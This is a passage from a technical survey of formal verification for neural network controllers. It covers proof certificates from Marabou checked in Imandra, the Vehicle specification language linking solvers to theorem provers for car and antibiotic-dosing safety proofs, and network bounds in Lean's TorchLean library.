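Take the claim that the output $y$ of the example network never reaches 1.1. The query asks for an input with $y \ge 1.1$. Let $z$ be the weighted sum of the output node, so that $z = 1 - h$ and $y = \max(0, z)$. Marabou also introduces an auxiliary variable for each ReLU, here $s = y - z$, which is never negative and is zero when the ReLU is active. One split is enough:

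1. If the output ReLU is inactive, $y = 0$. This gives the inequality $-y \ge 0$, and the query gives $y - 1.1 \ge 0$. Adding them leaves −1.1, which is negative.
2. If it is active, $s = 0$ and therefore $y + h = 1$. This contradicts $y \ge 1.1$ and $h \ge 0$.

To put the second contradiction into the form of Farkas' lemma, multiply each of the two equations by −1 and add the inequalities $y - 1.1 \ge 0$, $h \ge 0$ and $-s \ge 0$:

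$$-(z + h - 1) \;-\; (y - z - s) \;+\; (y - 1.1) \;+\; h \;+\; (-s) \;=\; -0.1$$

The leaf only has to store the multipliers of the equations. After the first two terms, $1 - h - y + s$ remains, and the sign of each variable determines which bound cancels it. The checker can therefore compute the other multipliers itself.

If the query were $y \ge 1$ instead, the same calculation would give 0 and the checker would reject the certificate. The rejection would be correct because the network can output 1, for instance when both inputs are equal.

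In practice, Marabou might never produce this tree, because bound propagation alone proves the claim. Marabou does some of this propagation in a preprocessing step before proof production starts, and the certificate doesn't cover that step.

### A checker with a soundness theorem

The first checker for these certificates was part of Marabou. It is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could contain the kind of errors it is supposed to catch. Isac and colleagues report that in their tests it rejected 77 leaves whose stored numbers didn't lead to a contradiction. They suspected that numerical instability usually caused the incorrect proofs.

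*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) proposed a replacement in Imandra, which has real numbers of unlimited precision and can both run a checker and prove theorems about it. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, describes the finished version, a short recursive program. At a branching, the program checks that the split belongs to a ReLU in the query or divides the range of one variable at some value. It then updates the bounds for each case and continues with both. At a leaf, it forms the sum from Farkas' lemma with exact arithmetic and accepts only if all the variables cancel and the constant is negative.

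A query consists of a matrix $A$ of equations, lower and upper bounds $l$ and $u$, and a list $C$ of ReLU constraints. The soundness theorem states that if the checker accepts a tree for this query, then no $x$ satisfies

$$A x = 0, \qquad l \le x \le u \qquad\text{and every constraint in } C.$$

The proof is by induction on the tree. For leaves, it uses the easy direction of Farkas' lemma. For branchings, the two cases cover all possibilities, so any solution of the query also solves one of the two smaller queries. If neither smaller query has a solution, the original query has none.

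One printed lemma in this argument mistakenly sets the upper bound of an active ReLU node's sum to zero, which would rule out every positive sum. The program and the written proof correctly set the lower bound to zero. Since Imandra proves the theorem about the program, the error probably affects only the printed text.

Imandra derived the structure of the induction from the program, but people had to supply the lemmas. Farkas' lemma and its auxiliary lemmas took nearly 200 lines. It was also unexpectedly hard to show that the inequalities at a leaf describe the same set of points as the query's bounds, because one definition looks up bounds by position and the other goes through the list from the start.

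The theorem doesn't cover Marabou, and it doesn't need to, because if a bug in the solver leads to an incorrect certificate, the checker rejects it and can identify the part of the tree that failed. Rejecting a correct certificate would be inconvenient but wouldn't make an unsafe network look safe.

### The price of exact checking

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two networks. One predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and the other steers a robot.

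| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates from Marabou | 293 | 213 |
| Certificates smaller than 5 MB | 276 | 180 |
| Of these, accepted by Imandra | 276 | 180 |
| Average time for Marabou to solve a query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time for the C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time for Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

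Neither checker rejected anything, so the test found no errors in Marabou's answers. But the selection was favourable, because Desmartin and colleagues chose benchmarks with queries that Marabou could solve quickly and left out the 50 largest certificates, about a tenth of the total.

Imandra took more than four and a half times as long to check the proofs as Marabou took to find the answer, and about 900 to 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. Half a minute per query is acceptable for a safety case that engineers prepare once. Checking would be a burden for the York team's method if each of its 10,000 boxes took that long, but the Segway network has only two ReLUs, so its certificates should be tiny.

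Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slow speed to exact arithmetic and the use of lists. Lists make the soundness proof easier but the calculation slower, and the earlier experiments with matrices point to the same trade-off. The team expects maps, which find an entry without stepping through the ones before it, to help considerably because most entries in a network's equations are zero.

They also had to disable one of Marabou's main techniques for larger problems. The technique uses the definition of ReLU to tighten bounds during the search. For example, if $z$ is at most 0.5, then so is $\max(0, z)$. Farkas' lemma doesn't justify such a step directly, because ReLU isn't linear. The Imandra checker includes rules for these steps, but as of 2025 no one had proved the rules sound.

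*PICID* (2025) instead writes Marabou's proofs in Alethe, a general format for solver proofs, and spells out the steps that tighten bounds with ReLUs. Before Marabou stores the numbers for a leaf, it tests whether they give a contradiction. If they don't, it marks the case for an external solver that is less sensitive to rounding, which can repair the proof or expose an error.

The size of the certificates may be a harder obstacle than the speed of the checker, because even a faster checker would have to read all the data. Each split adds a leaf with its own list of numbers, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues describe the proofs as often extremely large, which limits their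 use.

### What users still have to trust

The soundness theorem is about a matrix, two lists of bounds and a list of constraints. It does not connect them to the network file or to the requirement an engineer had in mind. If someone types 11 instead of 1.1 in the query about the example network, Marabou will produce a correct certificate and Imandra will accept it, but this will prove only that the output never reaches 11.

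The requirement fixes only the input and output bounds, and Marabou computes the rest by propagating the input bounds through the network. The checker takes all of these bounds as part of the query. If rounding made a computed bound slightly too tight, the query would exclude some values that the network can produce, and a counterexample could be among them. The certificate would still be correct for the query as stated. Recomputing these bounds with exact arithmetic would remove this risk and should take little computation compared with checking the tree.

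Imandra is also part of the trusted base. It belongs to the tradition of Boyer and Moore's provers, which usually have no small kernel that rechecks every inference, so a bug in its simplifier could affect the soundness theorem. Desmartin and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to rebuilding the checker in Isabelle/HOL, Rocq or Lean. An Isabelle version would suit the York team, which currently has to trust Marabou's answers.

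The checker uses exact arithmetic, but the device running the network still rounds. If the proved limit is 1.1 and the true maximum is 1, rounding in a network this small is harmless. When the margin is tiny, though, rounding could make the network violate the requirement, so a proof about the running code needs a model of floating-point arithmetic, which George and colleagues provide in Lean.

Desmartin and colleagues plan a verified translation of the requirement from a Vehicle specification into Marabou's queries. Daggitt and colleagues can also export a Vehicle specification to Imandra, one of four provers they support, for use in a proof about the whole system.

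## System safety proofs that use a network's verified property

The York team proved that its network stays close to the Segway's original controller, but nobody has shown that every controller this close keeps the robot upright. For the car in a cross-wind, Daggitt and colleagues use a solver to prove that the network satisfies the condition $\psi$, and a theorem prover to prove that $\psi$ is enough to keep the car safe. Their specification language, Vehicle, passes $\psi$ from the solver to the theorem prover.

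### Keeping the car on the road

Boyer, Green and Moore proved the car theorem in 1990 for a conventional controller. The road is 6 units wide, so the car's position $p$ must stay within 3 of the centre line. At each step the wind speed $w$ shifts by some amount $d$, at most 1 in either direction. The car then moves, its sensor takes a reading $s$ with an error $e$ of at most 0.25, and the controller $c$ adjusts the car's sideways velocity $v$. With a prime for each new value, the model is

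$$w' = w + d', \qquad p' = p + v + w', \qquad s' = p' + e', \qquad v' = v + c(s', s)$$

The controller's only inputs are the new and the old reading, so it has to compensate for a wind that it can't measure. The condition $\psi$ is that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

$$|\,c(s', s) + 2s' - s\,| < 1.25$$

The expression $2s' - s$ equals $s' + (s' - s)$, which is the position the car would reach, according to its sensor, if it repeated its last move. An ideal controller would cancel that position by changing the velocity by $-2s' + s$, and $\psi$ allows the network's output to differ from this target by up to 1.25. For example, if the sensor reading was 0.5 and is now 1, the target is −1.5, and any change between −2.75 and −0.25 satisfies $\psi$. Conformance has the same form, with the old controller's formula as the target.

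To see why 1.25 is enough, write $c(s', s) = -2s' + s + \delta$ with $|\delta| < 1.25$ and follow the car for one more step. If the wind shifts by $d''$, the next position is

$$p'' = p' + v' + w'' = p' + (v + w') + c(s', s) + d''$$

The car's last move was $v + w' = p' - p$. Substituting this, together with $s' = p' + e'$ and $s = p + e$, gives

$$p'' = 2p' - p - 2(p' + e') + (p + e) + \delta + d'' = d'' - 2e' + e + \delta$$

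The old positions, the velocity and the wind speed have cancelled. The remaining terms total less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3 in absolute value, so the car is still on the road. The sensor is off by at most 0.25, so the next reading is within 3.25, which is the range $\psi$ assumes.

This sounds circular, because $\psi$ applies only while the readings stay in range, and they stay in range only because $\psi$ applied earlier. Induction resolves this, but it needs a suitable invariant. "The car is on the road" is too weak, because a car at 2.9 with a velocity of 1 in still air is on the road now and may be off it a step later. One invariant that works is

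$$|p + v + w| < 2, \qquad |s - p| \le 0.25, \qquad |p| \le 3$$

The sum $p + v + w$ is where the car would go next if the wind didn't change. Because this sum is below 2 in size, a wind shift of at most 1 keeps the car within 3 of the centre. After the step, the calculation above gives $p' + v' + w' = -2e' + e + \delta$, which is again below 2 in size. A car at rest on the centre line in still air satisfies all three conditions. Daggitt and colleagues do the induction in Agda over a list of wind shifts and sensor errors of any length, so a single proof covers any number of steps.

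The same calculation shows how a less accurate sensor would tighten the requirement on the network. With sensor errors of up to 0.5, the wind and the sensor together could account for 2.5 of the 3 units, so the network's output would have to be within 0.5 of its target. With errors of up to two thirds, they could account for all 3 units, leaving no margin for error in the network's output.

### Computing the reachable states instead

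Reachability tools start from a set of possible states, compute a set that contains every state the system can be in one step later, and repeat, so nobody has to find an invariant. A single automatic calculation covers the network, the software and the physics. But the guarantee covers only the steps that have been computed. Each computed set is also slightly too large, and the excess can grow from step to step until the set includes unsafe states. Daggitt and colleagues say that these proofs rarely cover more than a few hundred steps.

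Even exact sets would not be enough for the car. The wind can rise by 1 at every step, which adds new wind speeds and matching car velocities, so the set never stops growing. The invariant avoids this problem because it bounds only the sum $p + v + w$ and leaves $v$ and $w$ free.

The theorem holds because the model sets no limit on how fast the car can move or how sharply the controller can change its velocity. This is a weakness, because after 100 steps of rising wind, $w = 100$ and the car needs a sideways velocity of around −100 to stay on the road. A proof for a real car would have to bound the wind speed and include the limits of the steering.

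Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, compared the two approaches on adaptive cruise control, where a car must not hit the car ahead. They ran four reachability tools on only 0.009% of the state space. One of them, NNV, took 711 seconds to show that the car stays safe for 0.1 seconds, a single control period. The other three, JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR, reached no verdict in any setting tried. Their own tool, N³V, took 124 seconds to verify a retrained version of the network for unlimited time and over the whole range of distances and speeds, except a small region at very short distances. The comparison somewhat favors N³V because the 124 seconds exclude the human work on the system proof.

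### An earlier proof with its halves joined on paper

Teuber and colleagues start from a control envelope, a rule that gives the safe actions in each state without choosing among them. People use KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with differential equations, to prove that any controller within the envelope is safe forever. The ModelPlex procedure then turns the envelope into a formula about the current state and the chosen action. In this method, $\psi$ is the condition that the network's action satisfies this formula in every state that satisfies the invariant, and the solver has to prove it.

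In the cruise control example, a car that closes in at speed $u$ and can brake at a rate $B$ needs a distance of $u^2/2B$ to match the speed of the car ahead. The invariant is that the gap is at least this long. With $B = 100$, a decision every 0.1 time units, a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, braking needs a distance of 3.125, so the state is safe. The car may not coast, because one period later the gap would be 2.5, which is less than the 3.125 it would still need.

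Near this state, the larger of two trained networks made a decision that led to a crash. N³V found that about 3% of the network's inputs led to unsafe actions and listed all the regions where this happened. Teuber and colleagues then retrained the network, starting some of the runs in those regions. Afterwards, only gaps of less than 0.08 remained unverified, and the researchers suggest an emergency brake for these.

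Marabou and similar solvers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot handle the term $u^2$ directly. N³V encloses the curved boundaries from both sides with straight pieces and passes the resulting linear queries to an ordinary solver. If the solver reports a possible counterexample, N³V checks the original condition there exactly, which is feasible because only one of the network's linear pieces applies.

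Teuber and colleagues also examined networks with 270 ReLUs that advise pilots to climb or descend. Each network handles one previous advisory, and the team checked eight networks against an intruder in level flight. Excluding the advisory that there is no conflict, two of the eight never lead to a collision from a state within the invariant. For each of the other six, N³V found thousands of regions with counterexamples. In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb, the network reverses the advice, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

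Teuber and colleagues proved by hand a general theorem that connects the solver's result to the KeYmaera X proof. If a sound solver finds no counterexample, the system is safe for unlimited time with the network in place of the envelope. Daggitt and colleagues, whose team includes Teuber, object that no machine checks whether the result and the proof fit together. The objection is fair, but the handwritten theorem has to be right only once. The greater risk is an error in a particular application, for instance if the solver's query differs slightly from the formula that the system proof needs. Vehicle aims to remove this risk by generating the query and the formula from the same text.

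### From metres to the network's inputs

The car's network takes normalised inputs, so readings from −4 to 4 metres become numbers from 0 to 1. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke et al., 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting a proof about the system, in metres, with a proof about the network, in normalised numbers. Theorem provers work poorly on conditions over thousands of normalised inputs, and solvers can't reason about the conversions between metres and normalised numbers.

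In Vehicle, the engineer writes the condition in metres and includes the conversion. With `s ! 0` for the new reading and `s ! 1` for the old one, the car's specification looks roughly like this:

```
@network
net : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

normalise s = foreach i . (s ! i + 4) / 8

inRange s = -3.25 <= s ! 0 <= 3.25 and -3.25 <= s ! 1 <= 3.25

nearTarget s =
  -1.25 < net (normalise s) ! 0 + 2 * (s ! 0) - s ! 1 < 1.25

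@property
safe = forall s . inRange s => nearTarget s
```

From this text, Vehicle generates a training loss by means of a differentiable logic, queries for Marabou and a file for the theorem prover. To produce the queries, it eliminates the variables in metres. Let $a = (s' + 4)/8$ and $b = (s + 4)/8$ be the network's inputs and $y$ its output. Both inputs then lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the condition on the output becomes

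$$2.75 < y + 16a - 8b < 5.25$$

Marabou therefore receives two queries, one for an input where the middle expression is at least 5.25 and one for an input where it is at most 2.75. Few people would recognise these numbers as a rule for staying on the road, and someone deriving them by hand could easily make a mistake. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to the original readings. For example, $a = b = 0.5$ means that both readings were zero.

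Vehicle can only verify specifications that the solver supports. If a specification is nonlinear, or mixes "for all" with "there is" in a way that Marabou can't handle, Vehicle rejects it and explains where the problem arises, which matters because some specifications run to more than 300 lines. Teuber and colleagues criticise the restriction to linear properties because it rules out conditions like the one for cruise control. According to Daggitt and colleagues in 2026, users can now write such conditions in Vehicle, but existing nonlinear solvers don't yet support the standard format that Vehicle needs to call them.

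### True, false and provable

The same specification also has to become a definition in a theorem prover, which is difficult because Agda and Rocq distinguish Booleans from propositions. A Boolean is a true or false value that a program computes. A proposition is a statement that someone may prove, even if no program can decide it. For a rational number $x$, the claim $x \le 0$ can be either, because a program can compare two fractions. The claim that the car's network meets its target for all readings can only be a proposition, because there are infinitely many readings and the prover has no definition of the network.

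Vehicle has a single type for both because its users include machine learning engineers who may not know the distinction. The translator must therefore work out which one each expression needs. Daggitt and colleagues give the example of a function `neg` that negates its argument. A specification might use `neg` in the condition of an "if", which must be a Boolean so that the prover can choose a branch, and also in front of a statement about all real numbers, which must be a proposition. In Agda, no single version of `neg` works in both places.

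The solution reuses Vehicle's type checker, which first replaces every Boolean operation with a placeholder that can stand for either version, and then looks for constraints. The condition of an "if" forces the Boolean version, and "for all" forces the proposition. The definition of `neg` doesn't force either version, so the checker keeps the placeholder and later produces two copies, `negBool` and `negProp`. If a user puts "for all" inside the condition of an "if", the constraints contradict each other and Vehicle reports an error.

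### One specification in four provers

Finally, a translator for each prover writes the definitions in that prover's syntax. Each prover also needs a small library for the parts of Vehicle it lacks, mainly tensors. Daggitt and colleagues proved the car theorem in all four provers.

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a tensor is part of its type | yes | yes | no | no |
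| Lines of code for tensors | 192 | 939 | 783, already available | 1,055 |
| Other lines in the prover | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |
| Lines for the translator in Vehicle | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| Prover notices if the network file changes | yes | yes | no | no |

Daggitt and colleagues report an average of 775 lines of prover code per system. The counts in the table average about 870, even without Isabelle's existing tensor library. Both figures are much smaller than the 64,000 lines of shared code in Vehicle that connect it to training software and solvers, which all the provers use.

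The line counts do not show the large differences in what people can do afterwards. Agda was the easiest to start with because the team knew it well, but its standard library has no real numbers. Vehicle therefore translates real numbers into fractions, which is sound only if the network avoids functions such as tanh. In Rocq, the team built its tensors on top of the matrices in MathComp, a large mathematical library, so it could reuse many of the matrix theorems. MathComp has since adopted the tensor library, which makes it available to others who work on networks in Rocq.

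Isabelle/HOL can't express a tensor's shape directly in its type. Adding a list of two numbers to a list of three gives an unspecified value instead of a type error. Vehicle therefore checks the shapes itself, then generates a type for each one, with a proof that the type isn't empty and rules for automatic conversion. Isabelle doesn't allow circular conversions, so the library contains a second, equivalent tensor type only to break the circle.

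Imandra treats every statement as a program that returns true or false, so it doesn't need to separate Booleans from propositions. But its libraries have no exponential function, logarithm or derivative, because someone would first have to define these as computations. The car example needs only addition and multiplication, so all four provers could handle it. Daggitt and colleagues needed Rocq for a drug dose that decays exponentially.

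### Dosing an antibiotic

The medical device in Daggitt and colleagues' second study gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network takes five inputs (the drug's concentration in the blood, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and returns a dose. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes and about 9,000 weights and biases. They trained it on simulated data, partly to show that some network can satisfy the specification, so the study doesn't test how well the device would treat real patients.

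The model treats the body as a single volume of blood $V$. The drug enters the blood at a rate $k_a$ and leaves it at a rate $k_e$. At time $t$ after a dose $D$, the dose contributes

$$C(D, t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

to the concentration. This contribution rises to a peak at $t^* = \ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a - k_e)$ and then falls. The device gives doses at regular intervals, and their contributions add up. The theorem is that the total never exceeds a limit $C_{safe}$, after any number of doses and at any moment, including the moments between doses.

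The condition on the network is that the current concentration $C$ plus the peak of the new dose stays within the limit:

$$C + C(\text{dose}, t^*) \le C_{safe}$$

This is sufficient only if doses are at least $t^*$ apart. All earlier doses are then past their peaks when the device gives a new one, so from that moment on they contribute at most $C$ in total. The new dose contributes at most its peak, so the combined concentration stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. If doses were closer together, the contribution of an earlier one might still be rising, and the concentration at the time of the new dose would no longer bound what the earlier doses contribute later.

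The exported Rocq file uses $k_a = 4.5$, $k_e = 3.5$, $V = 10$, a limit of 30 and an interval of 2. The peak then comes after about 0.25, well within the interval, and each unit of the dose adds about 0.0415 to the concentration at that point. At a concentration of 20, the network can therefore give a dose of up to about 240 without exceeding the limit.

The dynamics are nonlinear, but for a given patient the peak is proportional to the dose, so $\psi$ is linear and Marabou can check it. This makes the example easier than cruise control, where the stopping distance depends on the square of the speed. The proportionality factor contains exponentials, which Marabou can't handle, so Vehicle uses decimal bounds for them, such as 0.4149 and 0.4150 for $e^{-k_e t^*}$. A Rocq library for numerical inequalities proves that the bounds are correct.

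The system proof takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq and uses about 200 definitions and theorems from existing libraries. Most of the proof concerns derivatives, continuity and the location of the peak. The model sets the contribution of a future dose to zero by taking a maximum, so the team also had to prove when the maximum of two functions has a derivative. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose prover that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time.

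The Rocq theorem holds for all positive parameters with $k_a \ne k_e$, but each run of Marabou covers only one set of values. A patient who eliminates the drug more slowly would need a new run, which the same network might fail. The theorem also rules out only overdoses, so a device that never gave any vancomycin would satisfy it. In the printed definition, the total that the theorem bounds includes only the device's doses. Any drug already in the patient's blood affects the first dose but isn't counted in that total.

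The exported properties also differ slightly from $\psi$. At a concentration of exactly 30, $\psi$ allows only a dose of zero, whereas the exported file requires a positive dose of less than 0.001. They differ because Marabou can't express strict inequalities, which is also why the York team added a millionth to its tolerance. The excess concentration is below 0.00005, which is clinically negligible, but $\psi$ as stated doesn't follow from these properties. Raising the limit in the theorem slightly should fix this.

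The command that Daggitt and colleagues print for the check also sets $k_a$ to 3.5 and $k_e$ to 4.5, the reverse of the exported values. If the check had used the swapped rates, this would be a more serious discrepancy, because the calculated peak would be about a fifth lower and the check would accept doses that take the concentration as high as 38.6. But Vehicle stores the parameters when it runs the check and reads them back for the export, so the printed command is probably just an example with the numbers swapped.

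### An axiom or an assumption

For all four provers, the exported file gives the network a name and a type but not its weights, and the prover accepts $\psi$ without a proof it could check. In Rocq and Imandra, $\psi$ is an axiom. In Agda, a macro calls Vehicle, which looks up the stored result of Marabou's run and confirms that the network file hasn't changed since. Rocq also has access to the stored result, but Isabelle/HOL and Imandra would still accept the old theorem if someone retrained the network.

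The Isabelle version uses a locale, which is a named context with its own assumptions. The car's locale fixes an arbitrary function `controller` and assumes that it satisfies $\psi$. A theorem proved inside the locale has the form "if a controller satisfies $\psi$, the car stays on the road", which is the system half of the decomposition. Isabelle's kernel checks this statement completely, and it remains true even if Marabou's result about the network is wrong.

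An axiom applies everywhere in the development, so it can do more damage. Suppose someone mistakenly required an output to be both above 1 and below 0, and a faulty solver confirmed it. No function satisfies this requirement, so the axiom would be contradictory and Rocq would accept a proof of any statement. Exhibiting a function that satisfies the requirement guards against this. For the car, $-2s' + s$ is such a function.

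Whether it uses an axiom or a locale, however, the safety proof applies to the actual car only if Marabou's answer is right and the condition in the prover is the one that Marabou checked. In 2024, Daggitt and colleagues reported Agda proofs that Vehicle translates specifications correctly into training losses and solver queries, but they had not proved the same for the files that go to theorem provers. In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues added a short argument that separating Booleans from propositions preserves a specification's meaning if the type checker is correct. The argument does not cover the last step, which writes the text for a particular prover. They consider the risk of a mismatch low because Vehicle's language is small.

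The Rocq file they print for the car suggests otherwise. The Agda version normalises readings with $(x + 4)/8$, but the Rocq version omits the brackets, which gives $x + 4/8$, or $x + 0.5$. For readings of 0.4 and −0.4, the network in the Rocq file therefore receives 0.9 and 0.1, and the axiom puts its output within 1.25 of −1.2. But Marabou checked the network with the correct normalisation, where inputs of 0.9 and 0.1 stand for readings of 3.2 and −3.2, and the output has to be within 1.25 of −9.6. No output can meet both bounds, so the printed axiom is false for every network that passes the check.

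Rocq can't detect the error, because it has no definition of the network to compare with the axiom. The proof about the car still succeeds, since it needs only that the combination of normalisation and network satisfies $\psi$. The missing brackets may be a fault of this version of the translator or of the printed listing, and would be easy to fix. Testing the exported definitions on a few inputs, as Brucker and Stell do when they import a network into Isabelle, would catch this kind of error.

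Some other gaps would be harder to close. Vehicle treats the network's arithmetic as exact, whereas deployed networks use 4- to 32-bit numbers. Daggitt and colleagues call this an open problem. Checking Marabou's certificates would remove the need to trust its results, and they point out that an Isabelle user could then replace the assumption in the locale with a proof about a concrete function. This would require defining the network in the prover, which Daggitt and colleagues consider impractical for realistic networks because PyTorch has some 3,500 operations and earlier formalisations supported three. However, the vancomycin network consists only of fully connected ReLU layers, which Brucker and Stell's model already covers.

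## Running, bounding and checking networks in Lean with TorchLean

TorchLean, a library by George and colleagues, defines the whole network inside the theorem prover Lean 4, whereas Vehicle gives a theorem prover only an assumption about the network. TorchLean imitates the interface of the machine learning framework PyTorch and turns a network into a graph of basic operations. It uses this same graph to run the network, differentiate it and bound its outputs.

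TorchLean covers only a selection of PyTorch's operations. It includes proven derivative rules for about forty operations, including convolution and softmax, but not for pooling, which many image classifiers use to shrink an image between layers.

### One graph, several kinds of number

In TorchLean, a tensor's shape is part of its type, as in Vehicle's Agda and Rocq files. A list of two numbers is a function from the positions 0 and 1 to numbers, and a matrix is a function from row numbers to such lists. If a program adds a list of two numbers to a list of three, Lean rejects the program before it runs.

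PyTorch can silently stretch a small tensor to fit a larger one, which hides mistakes. Suppose a network computes the scores (1, 2) and (3, 4) for two images, with one score per class. Adding a bias of 10 to the first class and 20 to the second should give (11, 22) and (13, 24). A program that mistakenly adds 10 to both scores of the first image and 20 to both scores of the second returns (11, 12) and (23, 24), which has the same shape. In TorchLean, the programmer has to write the stretching as a separate operation with its own type. With exactly two images and two classes, the correct and wrong versions still have the same type, so Lean catches this mistake only if the numbers of images and classes differ or the program has to work for any number of images.

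The graph is a list of nodes, each of which uses only earlier ones. The example network becomes the first four nodes below, and the fifth adds a quantity to ask questions about, $y + x_1 - x_2$:

```
d = x1 − x2
h = relu(d)
z = 1 − h
y = relu(z)
s = y + d
```

The operations work for any number type that supports addition, multiplication, comparison and a few standard functions. Real numbers suit proofs, and 32-bit floats describe what a device computes. With intervals, each node has a range instead of a single value. With affine bounds, each node's value lies between two linear functions of the inputs.

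| Node | Real numbers, input (0.1, 0) | 32-bit floats, same input | Intervals, all inputs from 0 to 1 | Affine bounds, all inputs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.1 | 0.1000000015 | [−1, 1] | exactly d |
| h | 0.1 | 0.1000000015 | [0, 1] | from d to (d + 1)/2 |
| z | 0.9 | 0.8999999762 | [0, 1] | from (1 − d)/2 to 1 − d |
| y | 0.9 | 0.8999999762 | [0, 1] | from (1 − d)/2 to 1 − d |
| s | 1 | 1 | [−1, 2] | from (1 + d)/2 to 1 |

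Nodes refer only to earlier nodes, so a graph has no loops. A network with feedback therefore needs a separate copy of its nodes for each time step, up to a fixed number of steps. Theorems about unlimited time can still be proved in Lean by reasoning about repeated applications of one graph. George and colleagues use this approach to prove that a Hopfield network's energy never rises.

For simple programs, they also prove that the graph gives the same result or error as the program, but not for every program that users can write in TorchLean. PyTorch networks must be imported. According to TorchLean's page in Lean's package index, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the checks on an imported graph don't prove that it matches the Python program. Brucker and Stell's importer for Isabelle has the same gap.

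### Derivatives of every graph at once

Backpropagation goes through the graph backwards. It starts with a number at the output, the seed, and multiplies by each node's own derivative on the way to the inputs. For `s` at the input (0.8, 0.3), with a seed of 1:

1. `s` is the sum of `y` and `d`, so both receive 1.
2. The output ReLU is active, so `z` also receives 1. Since `z` is 1 − `h`, `h` receives −1.
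3. The hidden ReLU is active too, so `d` receives −1 from `h`, in addition to the 1 it received directly.
4. These contributions add up to 0, so both inputs receive 0.

The result is correct because $s$ equals 1 whenever $x_1 \ge x_2$ and so doesn't change near this input. The last step must add the two contributions, since a program that kept only one would return a derivative of 1 or −1.

The first section's theorem about backpropagation covers any graph $G$ over the real numbers whose tensor shapes fit together and whose operations all have correct derivative rules. For an input $x$ and a seed $v$,

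$$\mathrm{backprop}(G, x, v) = (DG(x))^{T}\,v$$

where $DG(x)$ is the matrix of all partial derivatives of the outputs at $x$. With a single output and $v = 1$, this is the gradient that training uses. The proof is by induction over the list of nodes. Each new node adds one application of the chain rule, so a new operation needs only a proof about its own derivative.

George and colleagues divide the proof into an algebraic part, which relates the forward and backward calculations, and a part that uses calculus. They describe the algebraic part as valid for any kind of number, including floats. This can't be exactly right, because rounded multiplication isn't associative. For a node that multiplies by $a$, the algebraic identity requires $(a\delta)v = \delta(av)$, and with rounding the two sides can differ in the last digit. This doesn't affect the theorem about real numbers, but computed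 gradients still contain rounding errors.

ReLU has no derivative at zero, so for networks with ReLUs the theorem applies only at inputs where no ReLU's sum is exactly zero. At (0.5, 0.5), increasing $x_1$ lowers the example network's output $y$, while decreasing $x_1$ leaves it unchanged. The program returns a fixed value at such a point, but the theorem does not cover that value.

This condition rules out real errors. The function $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. But at $x = 0$, backpropagation returns 0 if the program treats ReLU's derivative at zero as 0, and 2 if the program treats it as 1.

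The theorem covers only first derivatives. Physics-informed networks approximate the solution of a physical equation, and bounding how far a network is from satisfying that equation also requires second derivatives. TorchLean calculates these bounds in a separate pass through the original graph.

### Intervals and affine bounds

The interval method finds the lowest possible value of a weighted sum by taking the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the highest possible value. For ReLU, it applies the function to both ends of the input's interval. George and colleagues prove that, for a supported set of operations, the value of every node lies in its interval. The proof again goes through the nodes in order, because a node's interval is correct if its inputs' intervals are.

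As with $y + x_1$ in the first section, the interval method does not track how values depend on each other. For $s$, it adds a $y$ between 0 and 1 to a $d$ between −1 and 1 and gets [−1, 2]. To reach 2, $y$ and $d$ would both have to be 1, but $y$ is 0 when $d$ is 1.

Affine bounds preserve this dependence. They pass through weighted sums without any loss, and they need an approximation only at a ReLU whose sum can have either sign. If the sum $d$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, then

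$$\alpha d \;\le\; \max(0, d) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(d - l)}{u - l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Here $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the upper line is $(d + 1)/2$. With $\alpha = 1$, $h$ lies between $d$ and $(d+1)/2$, and $z = 1 - h$ lies between $(1-d)/2$ and $1 - d$. The interval for $z$ shows that it is never negative, so the output ReLU changes nothing and $y$ has the same bounds as $z$. Adding $d$ gives

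$$\frac{1 + d}{2} \;\le\; s \;\le\; 1$$

Since $d \ge -1$, $s$ lies between 0 and 1. This range is exact, because $s$ is 1 when both inputs are equal and 0 when they are (0, 1).

The upper bound on $s$ depends on $\alpha$. In general, $s \le 1 + (1 - \alpha)d$, so with $\alpha = 0$ the limit is 2, which is no better than the interval. George and colleagues use this slope in a code sketch. But $\alpha = 0$ is the right choice for proving $y \le 1$, because the bound on $y$ is $1 - \alpha d$, which rises to 2 when $\alpha = 1$ and $d = -1$. The best slope therefore depends on the bound being proved, and a network with thousands of ReLUs has thousands of slopes to choose. The solver α-CROWN searches for good ones, but TorchLean's version doesn't yet include the full search.

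### Checking bounds from an outside tool

Any α from 0 to 1 gives correct bounds, so Lean doesn't need to know how a solver found its slopes. The outside tool can write a file that lists an interval, affine bounds and, where needed, an α for every node. For the example network, the file would contain α = 1 for `h` and the bounds from the last two columns of the table. A checker in Lean then goes through the nodes in order:

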